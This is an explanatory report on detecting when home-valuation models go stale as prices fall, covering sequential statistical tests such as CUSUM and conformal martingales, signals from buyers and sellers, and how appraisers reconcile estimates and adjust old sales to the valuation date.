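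Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed average thresholded confidence (ATC), which estimates a model's accuracy on new cases from its confidence in each one. If a model was right on 80% of past cases, ATC finds the confidence level that 80% of those cases exceeded. If only 70% of new cases exceed that level, it estimates the new accuracy at 70%. A company running an automated valuation model (AVM) could count a valuation as right if it was within 10% of the sale price, and treat a low forecast standard deviation (FSD) as high confidence.

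In Garg and colleagues' experiments, mostly on images, ATC was typically two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. One variant's estimates of accuracy were off by an average of 0.8 percentage points on new versions of a large collection of photographs, but by about 7 to 18 points when the new images showed kinds of objects missing from the training data, such as unfamiliar breeds of animal. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, have since reduced the error by 43% on real-world image classification tasks, partly by adjusting confidence separately for each category.

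In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) trained a second model to predict the first model's errors. One of their four datasets was California house prices. The second model predicted the size of errors poorly but still identified 40% to 90% of the cases with large errors. An alarm goes off when the share of cases it flags rises.

Amoukou and colleagues created a change by removing most examples of certain kinds of cases from the training data and later bringing them back. This is covariate shift, as when an iBuyer moves into a neighbourhood with few sales in its model's training data. The house-price result is therefore no evidence that the method would detect a fall in the price of homes that are well represented in that data.

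### Two markets with the same homes

Two hypothetical cities have homes with exactly the same descriptions, all valued by the model from the first worked example, which has a 5% spread of errors. Prices are stable in one city but have just fallen 6% in the other, and the model's valuations do not reflect the fall.

| | Stable city | City after the fall |
|---|---|---|
| PSI | 0 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the old-versus-new classifier | 50% | 50% |
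| FSD | 5% | 5% |
| Estimated share within 10% | 95% | 95% |
| Typical sale price of a home valued at $400,000 | $400,000 | $376,000 |
| Actual share within 10% | 95% | 79% |

The first four figures depend only on the model, its past errors and the descriptions of the homes, so they must be the same in both cities. Any test that uses only this information and gives a false alarm in 5% of stable cities will detect only 5% of these falls.

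Garg and colleagues proved that nobody can determine a model's accuracy on new inputs without an assumption that fixes how those inputs relate to outcomes, even with perfect knowledge of the old inputs and outcomes and of the new inputs. The usual assumption, according to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), is that this relation hasn't changed. An iBuyer that makes this assumption rules out the very change it needs to detect.

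In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) took data on 1.37 million consumer loans and changed only which loans defaulted. The population stability index (PSI) and three other monitors stayed the same. Pullu and colleagues used artificial data in which the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. The PSI and similar tests missed the change in four of five groups of datasets, and detected it in the fifth only because of a quirk in how the data were generated. Tests that examined inputs and outcomes together detected it in all five, but in housing these would need sale prices.

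A real fall in prices may also change the mix of homes for sale, for example if owners of expensive houses postpone selling. An input test could then raise an alarm, but the change in the mix would be a poor guide to how far prices had fallen. Input tests are more useful when the inputs include asking prices and days since listing, as they do for the Zestimate on listed homes, because sellers adjust their asking prices and buyers act faster or slower when the market changes.

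### Early signals from buyers and sellers

Solozobov lists rejection rates and the number of cases sent for manual review among the signals a lender can watch while it waits for outcomes. He warns that these signals can stay within their normal range during gradual change. Housing has more signals of this kind, because owners, buyers and agents all make decisions before a sale closes.

| Signal | How soon | What it can reveal | What else could move it |
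|---|---|---|---|
| Share of offers accepted | Days after the offer | Offers have risen compared with what owners expect to get elsewhere | Lower fees, a competitor leaving, offers on different kinds of homes |
| Pending sales (homes under contract) | Days after the contract | Fewer buyers are agreeing to buy | Season, a shortage of homes for sale |
| Price cuts | A few weeks after listing | Buyers won't pay what sellers first asked | Sellers starting with unrealistic prices |
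| Time on market | Weeks after listing | Buyers are scarcer or more cautious | Season, more unusual homes for sale |
| Sale-to-list ratio (sale price divided by asking price) | At contract for the company's own homes, usually after closing for others | Buyers are bargaining harder or bidding less | Agents setting low asking prices to attract bids |

Time on market can mislead if it includes only homes that have sold. In a weakening market, the most attractive homes may still sell within a week while the others stay unsold, so the average for sold homes hardly changes. The company should also track how long unsold homes have been listed. For signals with a strong seasonal pattern, it should compare each month with the same month in earlier years.

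These signals can move before recorded prices simply because prices are recorded some time after they are agreed. If a sale takes six weeks to close, a price recorded on 1 August was agreed in mid-June. A signal from late July can therefore help correct an estimate of today's value even if it moves at the same time as the market. To improve a resale forecast, the signal has to move before agreed prices do.

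Market-wide figures are rarely enough to tell whether a signal, such as how quickly homes sell, changes before prices do. In the spring of 2021, for example, American homes sold unusually quickly while prices rose fast, but that doesn't show which change came first. An iBuyer can test this in its own records by checking whether the signal would have improved its past resale forecasts, using only data available when it made them.

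### When more owners accept

Suppose an iBuyer makes 500 offers a week and owners normally accept 10% of them, about the rate Zillow reported for serious sellers. Each owner has a lowest acceptable price. The gap between the offer and that price varies from owner to owner along a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 7% of the home's value. If offers become too high by some percentage, then

acceptance rate = Φ(−1.28 + percentage too high / 7%)

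From 1 June, prices fall by 1% a month, but the model keeps valuing homes at June prices. Owners hear from agents that the market has weakened and lower the price they will accept at the same rate.

| Date | Offers too high by | Acceptance rate | Offers accepted that week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June | 0% | 10.0% | 50 |
| 1 July | 1% | 12.7% | 64 |
| 1 August | 2% | 16.0% | 80 |
| 1 September | 3% | 19.7% | 98 |

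In a stable market, the number accepted would be between about 37 and 63 in 95% of weeks. The July figure is just outside that range, and the August figure is far outside it. If sales took six weeks to close, those recorded on 1 August would show a price fall of only about 0.5%.

The company is buying almost twice as many homes in September as in June, which a sales team could easily mistake for success. Adverse selection adds to the overpayment.

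The warning depends on owners knowing more about the market than the model does. If they still expect June prices, they will keep refusing offers that are already too high, and the acceptance rate won't change. Owners may also hold out for more when homes are selling quickly, so the acceptance rate could fail to show that offers are too high.

If managers add an overlay that raises offers, more owners will accept because the offers are higher. To account for this, the company should record both the model's value and the final offer, and compare acceptance rates only between offers that were the same percentage of the model's value. If acceptance still rises while price cuts increase and unsold homes stay listed longer, a falling market is a likely explanation. If acceptance rises but homes are selling as fast as before, a competitor may have left or the mix of owners asking for offers may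 have changed.

The company can also estimate how much too high its offers are by reducing a random tenth of them by 3%. In June, owners would accept only about 4% of the reduced offers. By September they would accept 10%, the normal rate for full offers, which suggests that the full offers are about 3% higher than they need to be. With only 50 reduced offers a week, the company would need several weeks of results for a reliable estimate.

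## Testing for change as sale prices arrive

When sale prices arrive, a company can check directly whether homes now sell for less than its model predicts. The simplest figure to watch is the weekly average residual. The company has to decide how large this figure must be before it reacts. A rule that is reliable for a single check can produce many false alarms if applied every week for years.

### The problem with checking every week

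An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate is designed for one check. If a company applies it to each week's sales separately and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93%. Xu (2026) simulated 36 monthly checks in *Which Loans, Not How Many*, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value at every check in only 14% to 18% of runs.

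Testing the average of all sales so far doesn't solve the problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, simulated this kind of repeated testing with random data whose average never changed. An ordinary lower bound on the average was wrong about 10% of the time at any one sample size, as intended. But when they recalculated it as data arrived, the share of runs in which it had been wrong at least once quickly passed 10%.

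The company could apply the Bonferroni correction to the planned checks, but each check would then need much stronger evidence. A sequential test instead sets its threshold for repeated checking from the start. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, describe two ways to limit its false alarms:

- The probability of ever raising a false alarm, however long the test runs.
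- The average run length, which is the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed.

A test with a finite average run length will eventually raise a false alarm. That may be acceptable if an alarm only prompts an analyst to take a closer look, but less so if it leads the company to stop buying homes. Even when the average run length is long, the chance of an early false alarm can be substantial.

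Detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm. Lowering a test's threshold shortens the delay but makes false alarms more frequent.

### Adding up small errors with CUSUM

A small bias can last for months without making any single week look unusual. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up the weekly errors so that a lasting bias builds up while random errors mostly cancel. A two-sided chart keeps one sum for prices above the predictions and one for prices below them:

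high sum = max(0, previous high sum + average residual − allowance)
low sum = max(0, previous low sum − average residual − allowance)

Both sums start at zero, and the alarm sounds when either one passes the threshold. The allowance stops small random errors from accumulating. It is usually half the size of the bias the company wants to detect.

Suppose a company sees 100 sales a week and the residuals have a standard deviation of 5%. If the residuals are independent, the weekly average has a standard error of 5%/√100, or 0.5%. The company chooses an allowance of 0.25% and a threshold of 2.5%. From week 5, homes sell for 1% less than predicted on average.

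| Week | Average residual | High sum | Low sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.4% | 0.15% | 0% |
| 2 | −0.6% | 0% | 0.35% |
| 3 | +0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | −0.3% | 0% | 0.05% |
| 5 | −0.9% | 0% | 0.70% |
| 6 | −1.3% | 0% | 1.75% |
| 7 | −0.6% | 0% | 2.10% |
| 8 | −1.2% | 0% | 3.05% |

The alarm sounds in week 8, the fourth week of the bias. The low sum was last at zero in week 3, which suggests the change began soon after.

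A simpler rule would sound an alarm when one week's average is more than three standard errors (1.5%) from zero. It would not have detected this change yet. The next table compares the two rules over many repetitions, assuming normally distributed errors.

| Lasting bias | Average weeks to alarm, CUSUM | Average weeks to alarm, single-week rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 465 | 370 |
| 0.25% | 38 | 155 |
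| 0.5% | 10 | 44 |
| 1% | 4 | 6 |
| 2% | 2 | 1.2 |

CUSUM raises fewer false alarms than the single-week rule, about one every nine years, and detects small biases much sooner. The single-week rule is faster only for large, sudden changes, so a company could use both if it accepts some extra false alarms.

### Adding the outcome delay

The four weeks start only when the affected sale prices reach the company. If the company relies on public records and sales take six weeks to close, a bias that begins on 1 June first appears in the data in mid-July, and the alarm sounds around mid-August.

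An iBuyer knows the resale price of each home as soon as it signs the sale contract. A sudden 1% fall in prices affects every home it sells from then on, including those it bought months earlier, so the chart still needs only about four weeks to detect it. A change in the trend takes longer to detect.

The earlier iBuyer holds homes for six months and still expects growth of 1% a month when prices stop rising on 1 June. If it buys and resells 100 homes a week, the average residual on resales falls by about 0.23 percentage points a week, and the low sum passes 2.5% in about the sixth week, raising the alarm. By then, homes are selling for about 1.4% less than forecast. But the roughly 600 homes bought since 1 June will sell for 6% less than forecast if prices stay flat, so the bias at the time of the alarm understates the loss on them.

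### Errors that homes share

The standard error of 0.5% is correct only if the 100 errors are independent. Homes in the same market share shocks, such as a change in mortgage rates or the closure of a large employer. These shocks don't cancel in the average, so the true standard error is

√(0.5%² + spread of the shared shock²)

A shared weekly shock with a spread of 0.5% raises the spread of individual errors only from 5% to 5.02%, but it raises the standard error of the weekly average to 0.71%. The table shows what happens if the company keeps its original settings, and how long detection takes if it raises the allowance and threshold in proportion to the true standard error.

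| Spread of shared shock | True standard error | Average weeks to a false alarm, original settings | Average weeks to detect a 1% bias, corrected settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50% | 465 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 0.71% | about 47 | about 6 |
| 1% | 1.12% | about 10 | about 12 |

Even with 10,000 sales a week, a shared shock of 0.5% keeps the standard error at 0.5% or more. The company should therefore estimate the standard error from how much its weekly averages varied during a stable period, rather than from individual sales. If shocks last several weeks, as they often will in housing, false alarms are even more frequent than in the table.

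Xu tested a possible solution on models that predict which mortgages borrowers will repay early. The first of two monitors tracked the total number of early repayments, and the second tracked which loans borrowers repaid early, given that total. When simulated shocks affected all loans together, the first monitor raised an alarm in 64% to 100% of runs and the second in only 5% to 7%.

An AVM company could do something similar by subtracting each week's average residual and checking whether the remaining errors had changed, for example because flats had become cheaper relative to houses. But subtracting the average would also remove the effect of a fall in prices that affected all homes equally.

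### Choosing the comparison period automatically

CUSUM needs a target to compare new errors with, here an average residual of zero. Adaptive windowing (ADWIN), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà proposed in 2007, compares recent errors with earlier ones instead. It keeps a window of past errors and tries many ways of splitting it into older and newer parts. If the average errors of the two parts differ by more than chance would explain, it drops the oldest errors.

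Suppose ADWIN's window has 16 weeks with an average residual of 0% followed by four weeks with an average of −1%. If the weekly errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of 0.28%, so it is about 3.6 standard errors from zero. This would probably be enough for ADWIN to drop the older weeks, although its threshold has to allow for all the splits it tries. The window grows while prices are stable and shrinks after a change. Shared shocks can mislead ADWIN too, since it treats the errors as independent.

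### Betting that the market has changed

According to *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), standard CUSUM requires strong assumptions about how the data are distributed before and after a change. A conformal test martingale avoids these by using only the ranks of the errors. Each new sale gets a conformal score, such as the size of its residual, and a p-value, which is the share of scores so far that are at least as large, with ties broken at random. If the sales are exchangeable, the p-values are independent and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

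The test then bets against this, starting with an imaginary $1 and betting on the next p-value before each sale. A simple bet that the p-value will be small multiplies the money by 1.5 − p. If p is 0.1, the money grows by 40%, and if p is 0.9, it shrinks by 40%. While the sales are exchangeable, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet is fair.

After a change, unusually large errors produce many small p-values. For example, p-values of 0.05, 0.30, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.20 turn $1 into

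1.45 × 1.20 × 1.40 × 1.48 × 1.30 ≈ $4.69

The alarm sounds when the money reaches a chosen amount, such as $20. In a fair game, the chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is at most 1 in 20. This result, Ville's inequality, holds however often the company checks, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%. With a threshold of $100, it is at most 1%.

In *Retrain or not retrain* (2021), Vladimir Vovk and colleagues proposed using such an alarm to decide when to retrain a model. In an experiment with wine-quality data, the imaginary money began to rise sharply soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰ times the starting amount.

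Gradual changes are harder to detect. In simulations by Podkopaev and Ramdas, conformal martingales detected only sharp changes consistently, and they behaved similarly during harmless and harmful drift. They couldn't detect a change that happened before the test began, because all the data came from the new conditions. Even after a real change, a martingale's value may eventually start to fall as the new conditions become normal.

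A long stable period can also delay an alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas showed that the delay of a standard conformal martingale can grow in proportion to the time before the change. Their method starts new bets regularly, so gains after a recent change don't have to make up for losses from years of stable data. In one simulation, this shortened the typical delay by a factor of up to about 350.

### Ignoring harmless changes in the mix of homes

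A standard conformal martingale can raise an alarm when only the mix of homes changes, even if the model's intervals are still valid. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by giving more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. A second martingale tests only the inputs. If the main test raises an alarm but the second doesn't, the likely cause is concept drift.

In an experiment with medical spending data, Prinster and colleagues changed the mix of patients in a way that didn't reduce coverage. The standard martingale raised an unnecessary alarm, while the weighted one adjusted to the change and raised none.

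They also introduced concept drift into three datasets and compared the average number of cases before an alarm. All the tests in the table limited the probability of ever raising a false alarm to 1%.

| Dataset | Weighted martingale | Standard martingale | Podkopaev and Ramdas's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 |
| Bicycle rentals | 190 | 192 | 603 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 |

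Both martingales detected changes about three to five times as fast as the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas, which tracks the model's loss directly. The weighting reduced unnecessary alarms but didn't make detection faster. With versions of the tests that limit the average run length instead, the gap in speed almost disappeared on two of the three datasets.

### Tracking how much worse the model has become

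Podkopaev and Ramdas's test raises an alarm only if the model has become worse by more than a tolerance the company chooses. The company first picks a loss between 0 and 1 for each sale. For example, the loss could be 1 if the price falls outside its 90% interval and 0 if it falls inside, which makes the average loss the miss rate. The test then has three steps:

1. Use past sales to calculate an upper bound on the old miss rate.
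2. After each new sale, calculate a lower bound on the current miss rate that remains valid under continuous checking.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus the tolerance.

Suppose 10% of 1,000 past sales fell outside their intervals. The company can then be 97.5% confident that the old miss rate was at most about 12%. If it tolerates an increase of 5 percentage points, it needs evidence that the current miss rate is above 17%.

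The test gets this evidence by betting as well. To test a possible miss rate m, it starts with $1 and updates it after each sale:

new capital = old capital × (1 + stake × (loss − m))

With m = 17% and a stake of 1, a miss multiplies the capital by 1.83 and a hit by 0.83. If the true miss rate is 17%, the average multiplier is 0.17 × 1.83 + 0.83 × 0.83 = 1, so the bet is fair. If the true miss rate is lower, the bet loses money on average.

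The company can rule out a miss rate of 17% or less when the capital reaches $40, because at such a rate the chance of the capital ever reaching $40 is at most 1/40, or 2.5%. There is also a 2.5% chance that the bound on the old miss rate was wrong, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most 5%.

The next table applies this to the model from the first worked example, assuming well-chosen stakes and a test that starts when prices fall.

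| Fall in prices the model misses | Miss rate | Approximate number of sales before an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | No alarm expected |
| 4% | 21% | 700 |
| 6% | 33% | 50 |

The pattern agrees with *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023), which shows that a related method's expected delay shortens as the increase in loss grows. The 2% fall stays within the tolerance, so an iBuyer should track the signed error as well as the miss rate.

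The betting bound assumes that the average loss stays constant during the test. For a drifting market, Podkopaev and Ramdas instead bound the average loss since monitoring began. This bound can respond slowly to a change after a long stable period. If the miss rate is 10% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 33%, the average takes 22 weeks to pass 17%, and the alarm comes after that.

Starting a new test after every sale avoids this, but the average number of sales before a false alarm is then guaranteed only to be at least 1 divided by each test's false alarm probability. If that probability is 5%, the guaranteed average is only 20 sales. To match the CUSUM chart's 465 weeks at 100 sales a week, each test would need a false alarm probability of about 0.002%.

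*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) extends the test to cases where few true outcomes are available. Another model estimates the missing outcomes, and the known ones are used to correct its average error. In an experiment with increasingly noisy images, the average loss passed the limit at step 600. The original test raised an alarm at about step 800 and the new one at about step 760. An iBuyer could use appraisals in place of some missing sale prices, but an improvement of this size wouldn't remove a delay of several months.

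### When the guarantee doesn't apply

These guarantees all depend on assumptions about how the errors are related. In *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing*, Han and Qu (2026) used a conformal martingale to monitor forecasts on five real data streams, including electricity use and traffic. If the errors had been exchangeable, at most about 7 of the 135 runs would have been expected to raise an alarm at a 5% false alarm rate, but all 135 did. On artificial exchangeable data, the same program raised an alarm in at most 1 of 60 runs.

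Some of the 135 runs may have contained real changes, because Han and Qu didn't assume the streams were stable. But when they fed artificial data without drift through the whole forecasting system, it still raised an alarm in all 60 runs. The system kept adjusting to recent errors, so its errors were no longer exchangeable.

In the real streams, consecutive forecasts also overlapped in 95 of their 96 time steps. An iBuyer's six-month resale forecasts overlap similarly, so the company should test its alarm on past stable periods before relying on a stated false alarm rate.

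### One market or many, and which reference to use

A company that operates in 20 cities could run a separate CUSUM chart for each. With the original settings and independent errors, it would get a false alarm in one of the cities about every 23 weeks. Raising each threshold from 2.5% to about 4% would restore the average of 465 weeks between false alarms across all the cities, but detecting a 1% bias would take about six weeks instead of four.

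A national chart can miss a local fall. If prices fall 3% in one of 20 equally large cities, the national average falls by only 0.15%. But a national chart is better than city charts for detecting a small bias that affects every city, provided shared shocks don't hide it, so it makes sense to run both.

The company must also decide whether to compare new errors with a fixed reference or with recent ones. Suppose the bias grows by 0.05 percentage points a week. Each new week's bias is then only about 0.23 points larger than the average of the previous eight weeks. This is less than the allowance of 0.25, so on average the sum doesn't build up, even though the bias reaches 2.6% after a year. With a fixed reference of zero, the chart would raise an alarm after about 15 weeks.

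### How retraining can hide a change

Retraining can have the same effect as a moving reference. Suppose prices fall by 0.25% a week and the company retrains its model every four weeks, which removes the bias completely. The bias over each four-week period is 0.25%, 0.5%, 0.75% and then 1%, so the low sum reaches only 1.5% after the allowance is subtracted each week. If the company resets the chart each time it retrains, the chart never raises an alarm, random error aside, although prices fall by about 12% in a year. If it keeps the old sum, the chart raises an alarm in the eighth week.

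Retraining does improve the model's estimates of current value, but the company's resale forecasts may still assume that prices will rise.

The company can keep a frozen copy of the old model and monitor it alongside the retrained one. It can also value the same homes with each new version. In this example, each version would value them about 1% lower than the last, and adding up these revisions would show the fall.

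Xu made this kind of comparison using data on 1.3 million American mortgages. One model was retrained every January on the previous ten years of data, while another stayed frozen from 2003. The main test planned in advance checked whether the relation between a model's scores and early repayment had weakened. From 2004 to 2015, it raised no alarm on the retrained model but raised one on the frozen model in March 2005.

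The evidence was weaker in the later data, from 2016 to August 2025. The same test raised no alarm on either the retrained model or one frozen in 2015, but a different test detected a weakening in the frozen model in April 2018.

Retraining can also cause an alarm. One of Xu's other tests raised an alarm on the retrained model in January 2005, the month it was first retrained after monitoring began. A new version of a model may put its scores on a different scale, which can look like a change in the market. The company should record every retraining date on its charts.

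### Responding to an alarm

Retraining immediately may not help much. Suppose a model gives equal weight to a year of sales and doesn't use the sale date. Four weeks after a 1% fall, only 400 of its 5,200 training sales reflect the new prices, so retraining would lower its valuations by only about 0.08%. Subtracting the measured bias from each estimate would work faster, although that bias is uncertain.

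Wider intervals can restore coverage but leave offers too high. Stopping purchases prevents further losses on new homes, but it also means missing good purchases if the alarm is false.

Automatic responses to alarms can also increase a model's error. In Han and Qu's system, each alarm made the forecasting model adapt more aggressively. During one disturbance in the weather data, repeated alarms raised one model's error to about 12 times what it was without the alarm system. With two other models, the errors grew out of control in all six runs. An iBuyer could test its planned response on past data, including periods with false alarms, before letting it change offers automatically.

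## Reconciling several estimates, as appraisers do

A company can check its model without waiting for sale prices by comparing the model's estimate with other estimates of the same home on the day it makes an offer. Professional appraisers often value a property in more than one way, explain the differences and tie the result to a particular date. Their methods are useful for models, although studies show that appraisers often apply them badly.

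### The three approaches

Appraisers have three approaches to value:

- Sales comparison adjusts the prices of similar homes, as a comparable-sales model does.
- The cost approach adds the value of the land to the cost of building the same house today, then subtracts depreciation for age and wear.
- The income approach values the rent a home could earn. For a house, the appraiser usually multiplies the monthly rent by the typical ratio of price to monthly rent among similar rented homes that have sold.

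Appraisers usually value houses by sales comparison. The cost approach works best for new or unusual buildings, and the income approach works only in areas where investors buy homes to rent out.

American appraisers follow the Uniform Standards of Professional Appraisal Practice (USPAP). In the final step of an appraisal, called reconciliation, they weigh the estimates from the different valuation approaches and explain the final figure. According to NEREJ, a New England property journal, USPAP requires appraisers to consider the quality and quantity of the data within each approach, and then how applicable and relevant each approach is to the property.

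Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from lenders, add more detailed rules. Under Fannie Mae's *B4-1.3-11, Valuation Analysis and Reconciliation* (2025), appraisers can't simply average the estimates from the different approaches, but they can use a weighted average if they explain it. They must report which approach they gave the most weight, and the final value must lie within the range of those estimates.

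### Three estimates that disagree

Suppose an appraiser values a house on 1 October, not yet knowing that prices have fallen 4% since 1 June. The house would have sold for $400,000 on 1 June and is now worth $384,000.

| Approach | Calculation | Estimate | Source of the prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales comparison | Average of three sales, adjusted for differences between the homes | $398,000 | Sales agreed between May and August |
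| Cost | $140,000 land + $320,000 rebuilding − $55,000 depreciation | $405,000 | Land sales from the spring, current building costs |
| Income | $2,350 monthly rent × 160 | $376,000 | Current rent, ratio from two September sales |

The plain average is $393,000, which is 2.3% too high. Two of the estimates are close to $400,000, but they agree partly because both use spring prices, so their agreement is a weak reason to dismiss the third as a mistake. The income estimate is based on only two sales, but they are the newest in the table. Two sales are too few to show that the market has fallen, but they are a good reason to check.

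### Adjusting old sales to the valuation date

Every appraisal has an effective date, the date on which the value applies. If prices have changed since a comparable home sold, the appraiser should make a market-conditions adjustment, also called a time adjustment. With a local price index, the calculation is

adjustment = sale price × (index on effective date / index on contract date − 1)

Suppose the index stood at 250 in May and on 1 June, 245 on 1 August and 240 on 1 October.

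| Contract date | Sale price | Time adjustment | Other differences | Adjusted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | $390,000 | −$15,600 | +$14,000 | $388,400 |
| 1 June | $410,000 | −$16,400 | −$10,000 | $383,600 |
| 1 August | $385,000 | −$7,900 | +$5,000 | $382,100 |

The average is now $384,700. Newer land sales also lower the land value to $124,000 and the cost estimate to $389,000. The appraiser might weight sales comparison at 70%, cost at 10% and income at 20%, for a final value of about $383,400. The appraiser could justify these weights by explaining that the three comparables closely resemble the house and now agree to within about $6,000, while the income estimate uses only two sales and the cost estimate relies on a rough depreciation figure.

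The October index may not be available on 1 October, and an index of completed sales lags behind agreed prices. Scott Reuter, chief appraiser for single-family homes at Freddie Mac, advises appraisers to do extra research when a change in the market does not yet show in completed sales. In a declining market, he suggests considering a final value near the low end of the range instead of the middle.

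Fannie Mae's *B4-1.3-09, Adjustments to Comparable Sales* (2025) tells appraisers to measure how the market changed between each comparable's contract date and the effective date. The general trend over the past year isn't enough to set the adjustment, because prices may have risen for eight months and then fallen for four. One report can therefore contain positive, negative and zero adjustments, as Fannie Mae's *Market Condition Adjustments* (2025) illustrates. Appraisers may use a price index, repeat sales or a statistical model, but they must describe their data and method. Freddie Mac's *Market Conditions Analysis Industry Resources* (2025) requires at least 12 months of market data in each report.

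Fannie Mae clarified its rule in December 2024. According to its *Appraiser Update* (2025), many appraisers made no time adjustments during the rapid price rises of 2020 to 2022 and gave no evidence for leaving them out. The company considers missing adjustments a greater credit risk in a falling market, because they make the home securing a loan look more valuable than it is.

It has since begun writing to appraisers who repeatedly break the rule. Some had calculated a rate of change and then ignored it without giving a reason. Fannie Mae's *Appraiser Update* (2026) reminds appraisers to support an adjustment of zero as rigorously as any other. An AVM that uses old sales without a time adjustment also, in effect, applies an adjustment of zero, usually without anyone having to justify it.

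### Stating what the value depends on

USPAP also has a rule for facts the appraiser can't confirm. An extraordinary assumption is one about uncertain information that could change the appraiser's conclusions if it proved false. For example, an appraiser who can't inspect a roof might assume it is sound. The report must state the assumption clearly and warn that it might have affected the result.

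An iBuyer could treat its growth forecast the same way. A resale forecast of $424,000 for a home worth $400,000 today would carry the note "assumes prices rise 6% in six months". Anyone approving the purchase could then see that the home would resell for only $400,000 if prices stayed flat.

### Declaring that a value is unusually uncertain

In Britain, valuers can declare "material valuation uncertainty", which means clients should rely on the valuation less than usual. The Royal Institution of Chartered Surveyors (RICS) recommended this declaration on 17 March 2020, six days after the World Health Organization declared COVID-19 a pandemic.

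The criteria RICS (2020) published in May require evidence that an unforeseen event has disrupted the market. The available data must also be inconsistent or missing, or the circumstances unprecedented. The uncertainty must be greater than people would normally expect and accept, and the valuer must say so expressly in the report. RICS considers a report misleading if leaving out the warning would make a client trust the value too much.

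The valuer still gives a figure, because a client may need one for its accounts. This separates the estimate from the confidence in it, which an AVM with an out-of-date FSD does not do.

RICS expected markets to be disrupted suddenly but recover gradually, so it did not plan to lift the declaration everywhere at once. A forum of valuers met regularly to consider each part of the market.

| Date | Main types of UK property for which the forum stopped recommending a declaration |
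|---|---|
| 14 May 2020 | Some food stores, primary healthcare buildings and properties with very long, secure leases |
| 11 June | Industrial and logistics property, professionally run rental housing |
| 7 July | Central London offices, professionally run student housing |
| 14 July to 28 August | Homes, starting with England and ending with Northern Ireland |
| 4 August | All other offices |
| 9 September | Nearly everything else |
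| 11 May 2021 | Hotels, leisure and other property valued on its trading potential |

The forum looked for enough completed sales that had begun after the restrictions started, and for signs that buyers, sellers and lenders were active again. It could also consider abandoned sales and rent collection. It waited longest on hotels because many had been closed, so valuers couldn't yet judge how much they would earn. The forum only made recommendations, so individual valuers could keep or remove the declaration but had to record their reasons.

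Small investors can normally withdraw from property funds on any day, at a price that depends on valuations of the funds' properties. Reuters reported that funds worth more than $8 billion suspended dealing in March 2020 when surveyors declared that they couldn't be sure of values.

Suspending withdrawals protects the investors who stay. Suppose a fund's buildings are valued at £100 million but are really worth £90 million. If investors with a fifth of the fund withdraw at the stated value, they take £20 million. The others are left with £70 million for holdings stated at £80 million, so they lose 12.5% instead of 10%.

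Some funds reopened as soon as their valuers removed the warning. Professional Adviser's *St. James's Place reopens property fund* describes one company that reopened three funds after its valuer, CBRE, lifted the warning it had issued on 18 March. But Baxter-Derrington (2021) reported in *RICS gives all clear for property sector but £5bn of investor capital* that almost £5 billion was still locked in suspended funds the following January. Richards (2020), who ran an association of property funds, said each fund also had to consider its investors' needs and its available cash. A fund with reliable valuations can still be unable to sell buildings quickly enough to pay everyone who wants to leave.

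### Appraisals that match the agreed price

When a buyer applies for a mortgage, the appraiser normally sees the purchase contract, including the price. An appraisal below that price can force the buyer to renegotiate, find more cash or give up the purchase. *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) examined appraisals for 17 million loans guaranteed by Fannie Mae between 1992 and 2015. About 64.5% of the appraisals were above the purchase price, 32.3% were exactly equal to it, and fewer than 4% were below it.

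Those figures alone don't prove bias, since sales with low appraisals may have fallen through or gone ahead at a lower price. The researchers therefore studied 8,533 foreclosed homes, each valued by two appraisers within six months. One appraiser did so before there was a buyer, and the other after seeing the contract.

| | Contract price unknown | Contract price known |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly equal to the contract price | 3.0% | 19.2% |
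| Within 10% of the contract price | 60.6% | 84.3% |
| Average difference from the contract price | −1.0% | +4.0% |

The second appraisal was 4.2% higher on average, after adjustment for changes in local prices. When appraisers knew the contract price, 92.7% of their values were at or above it.

Seeing the contract price made the appraisals look more accurate, as an asking price does for the Zestimate. The contract price shows what a real buyer agreed to pay, so some movement towards it is reasonable. But an appraiser using it only as evidence would revise low and high values alike. The second appraisers nearly always gave more weight to the expensive comparables when a plain average of the adjusted comparables was below the contract price, but rarely did so when the average was already at or above it.

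The first appraisals were not a perfect standard either. The two appraisers reported different numbers of bedrooms for 8.7% of the homes and agreed on the quality of construction only 60.1% of the time. Some disagreement therefore comes from carelessness or unclear definitions rather than from the market.

In *The Influence of Contract Prices and Relationships on Collateral Valuation*, Eriksen, Fout and colleagues later analyzed 6.5 million appraisals from 2013 to 2017. They concluded that most of the bias they identified came from how appraisers weighted the comparables. When equal weights would have produced a value below the contract price, appraisers used unequal weights to reach that price in over 69% of cases. Appraisers were most likely to do this for the lenders, loan officers and brokers they worked with most often.

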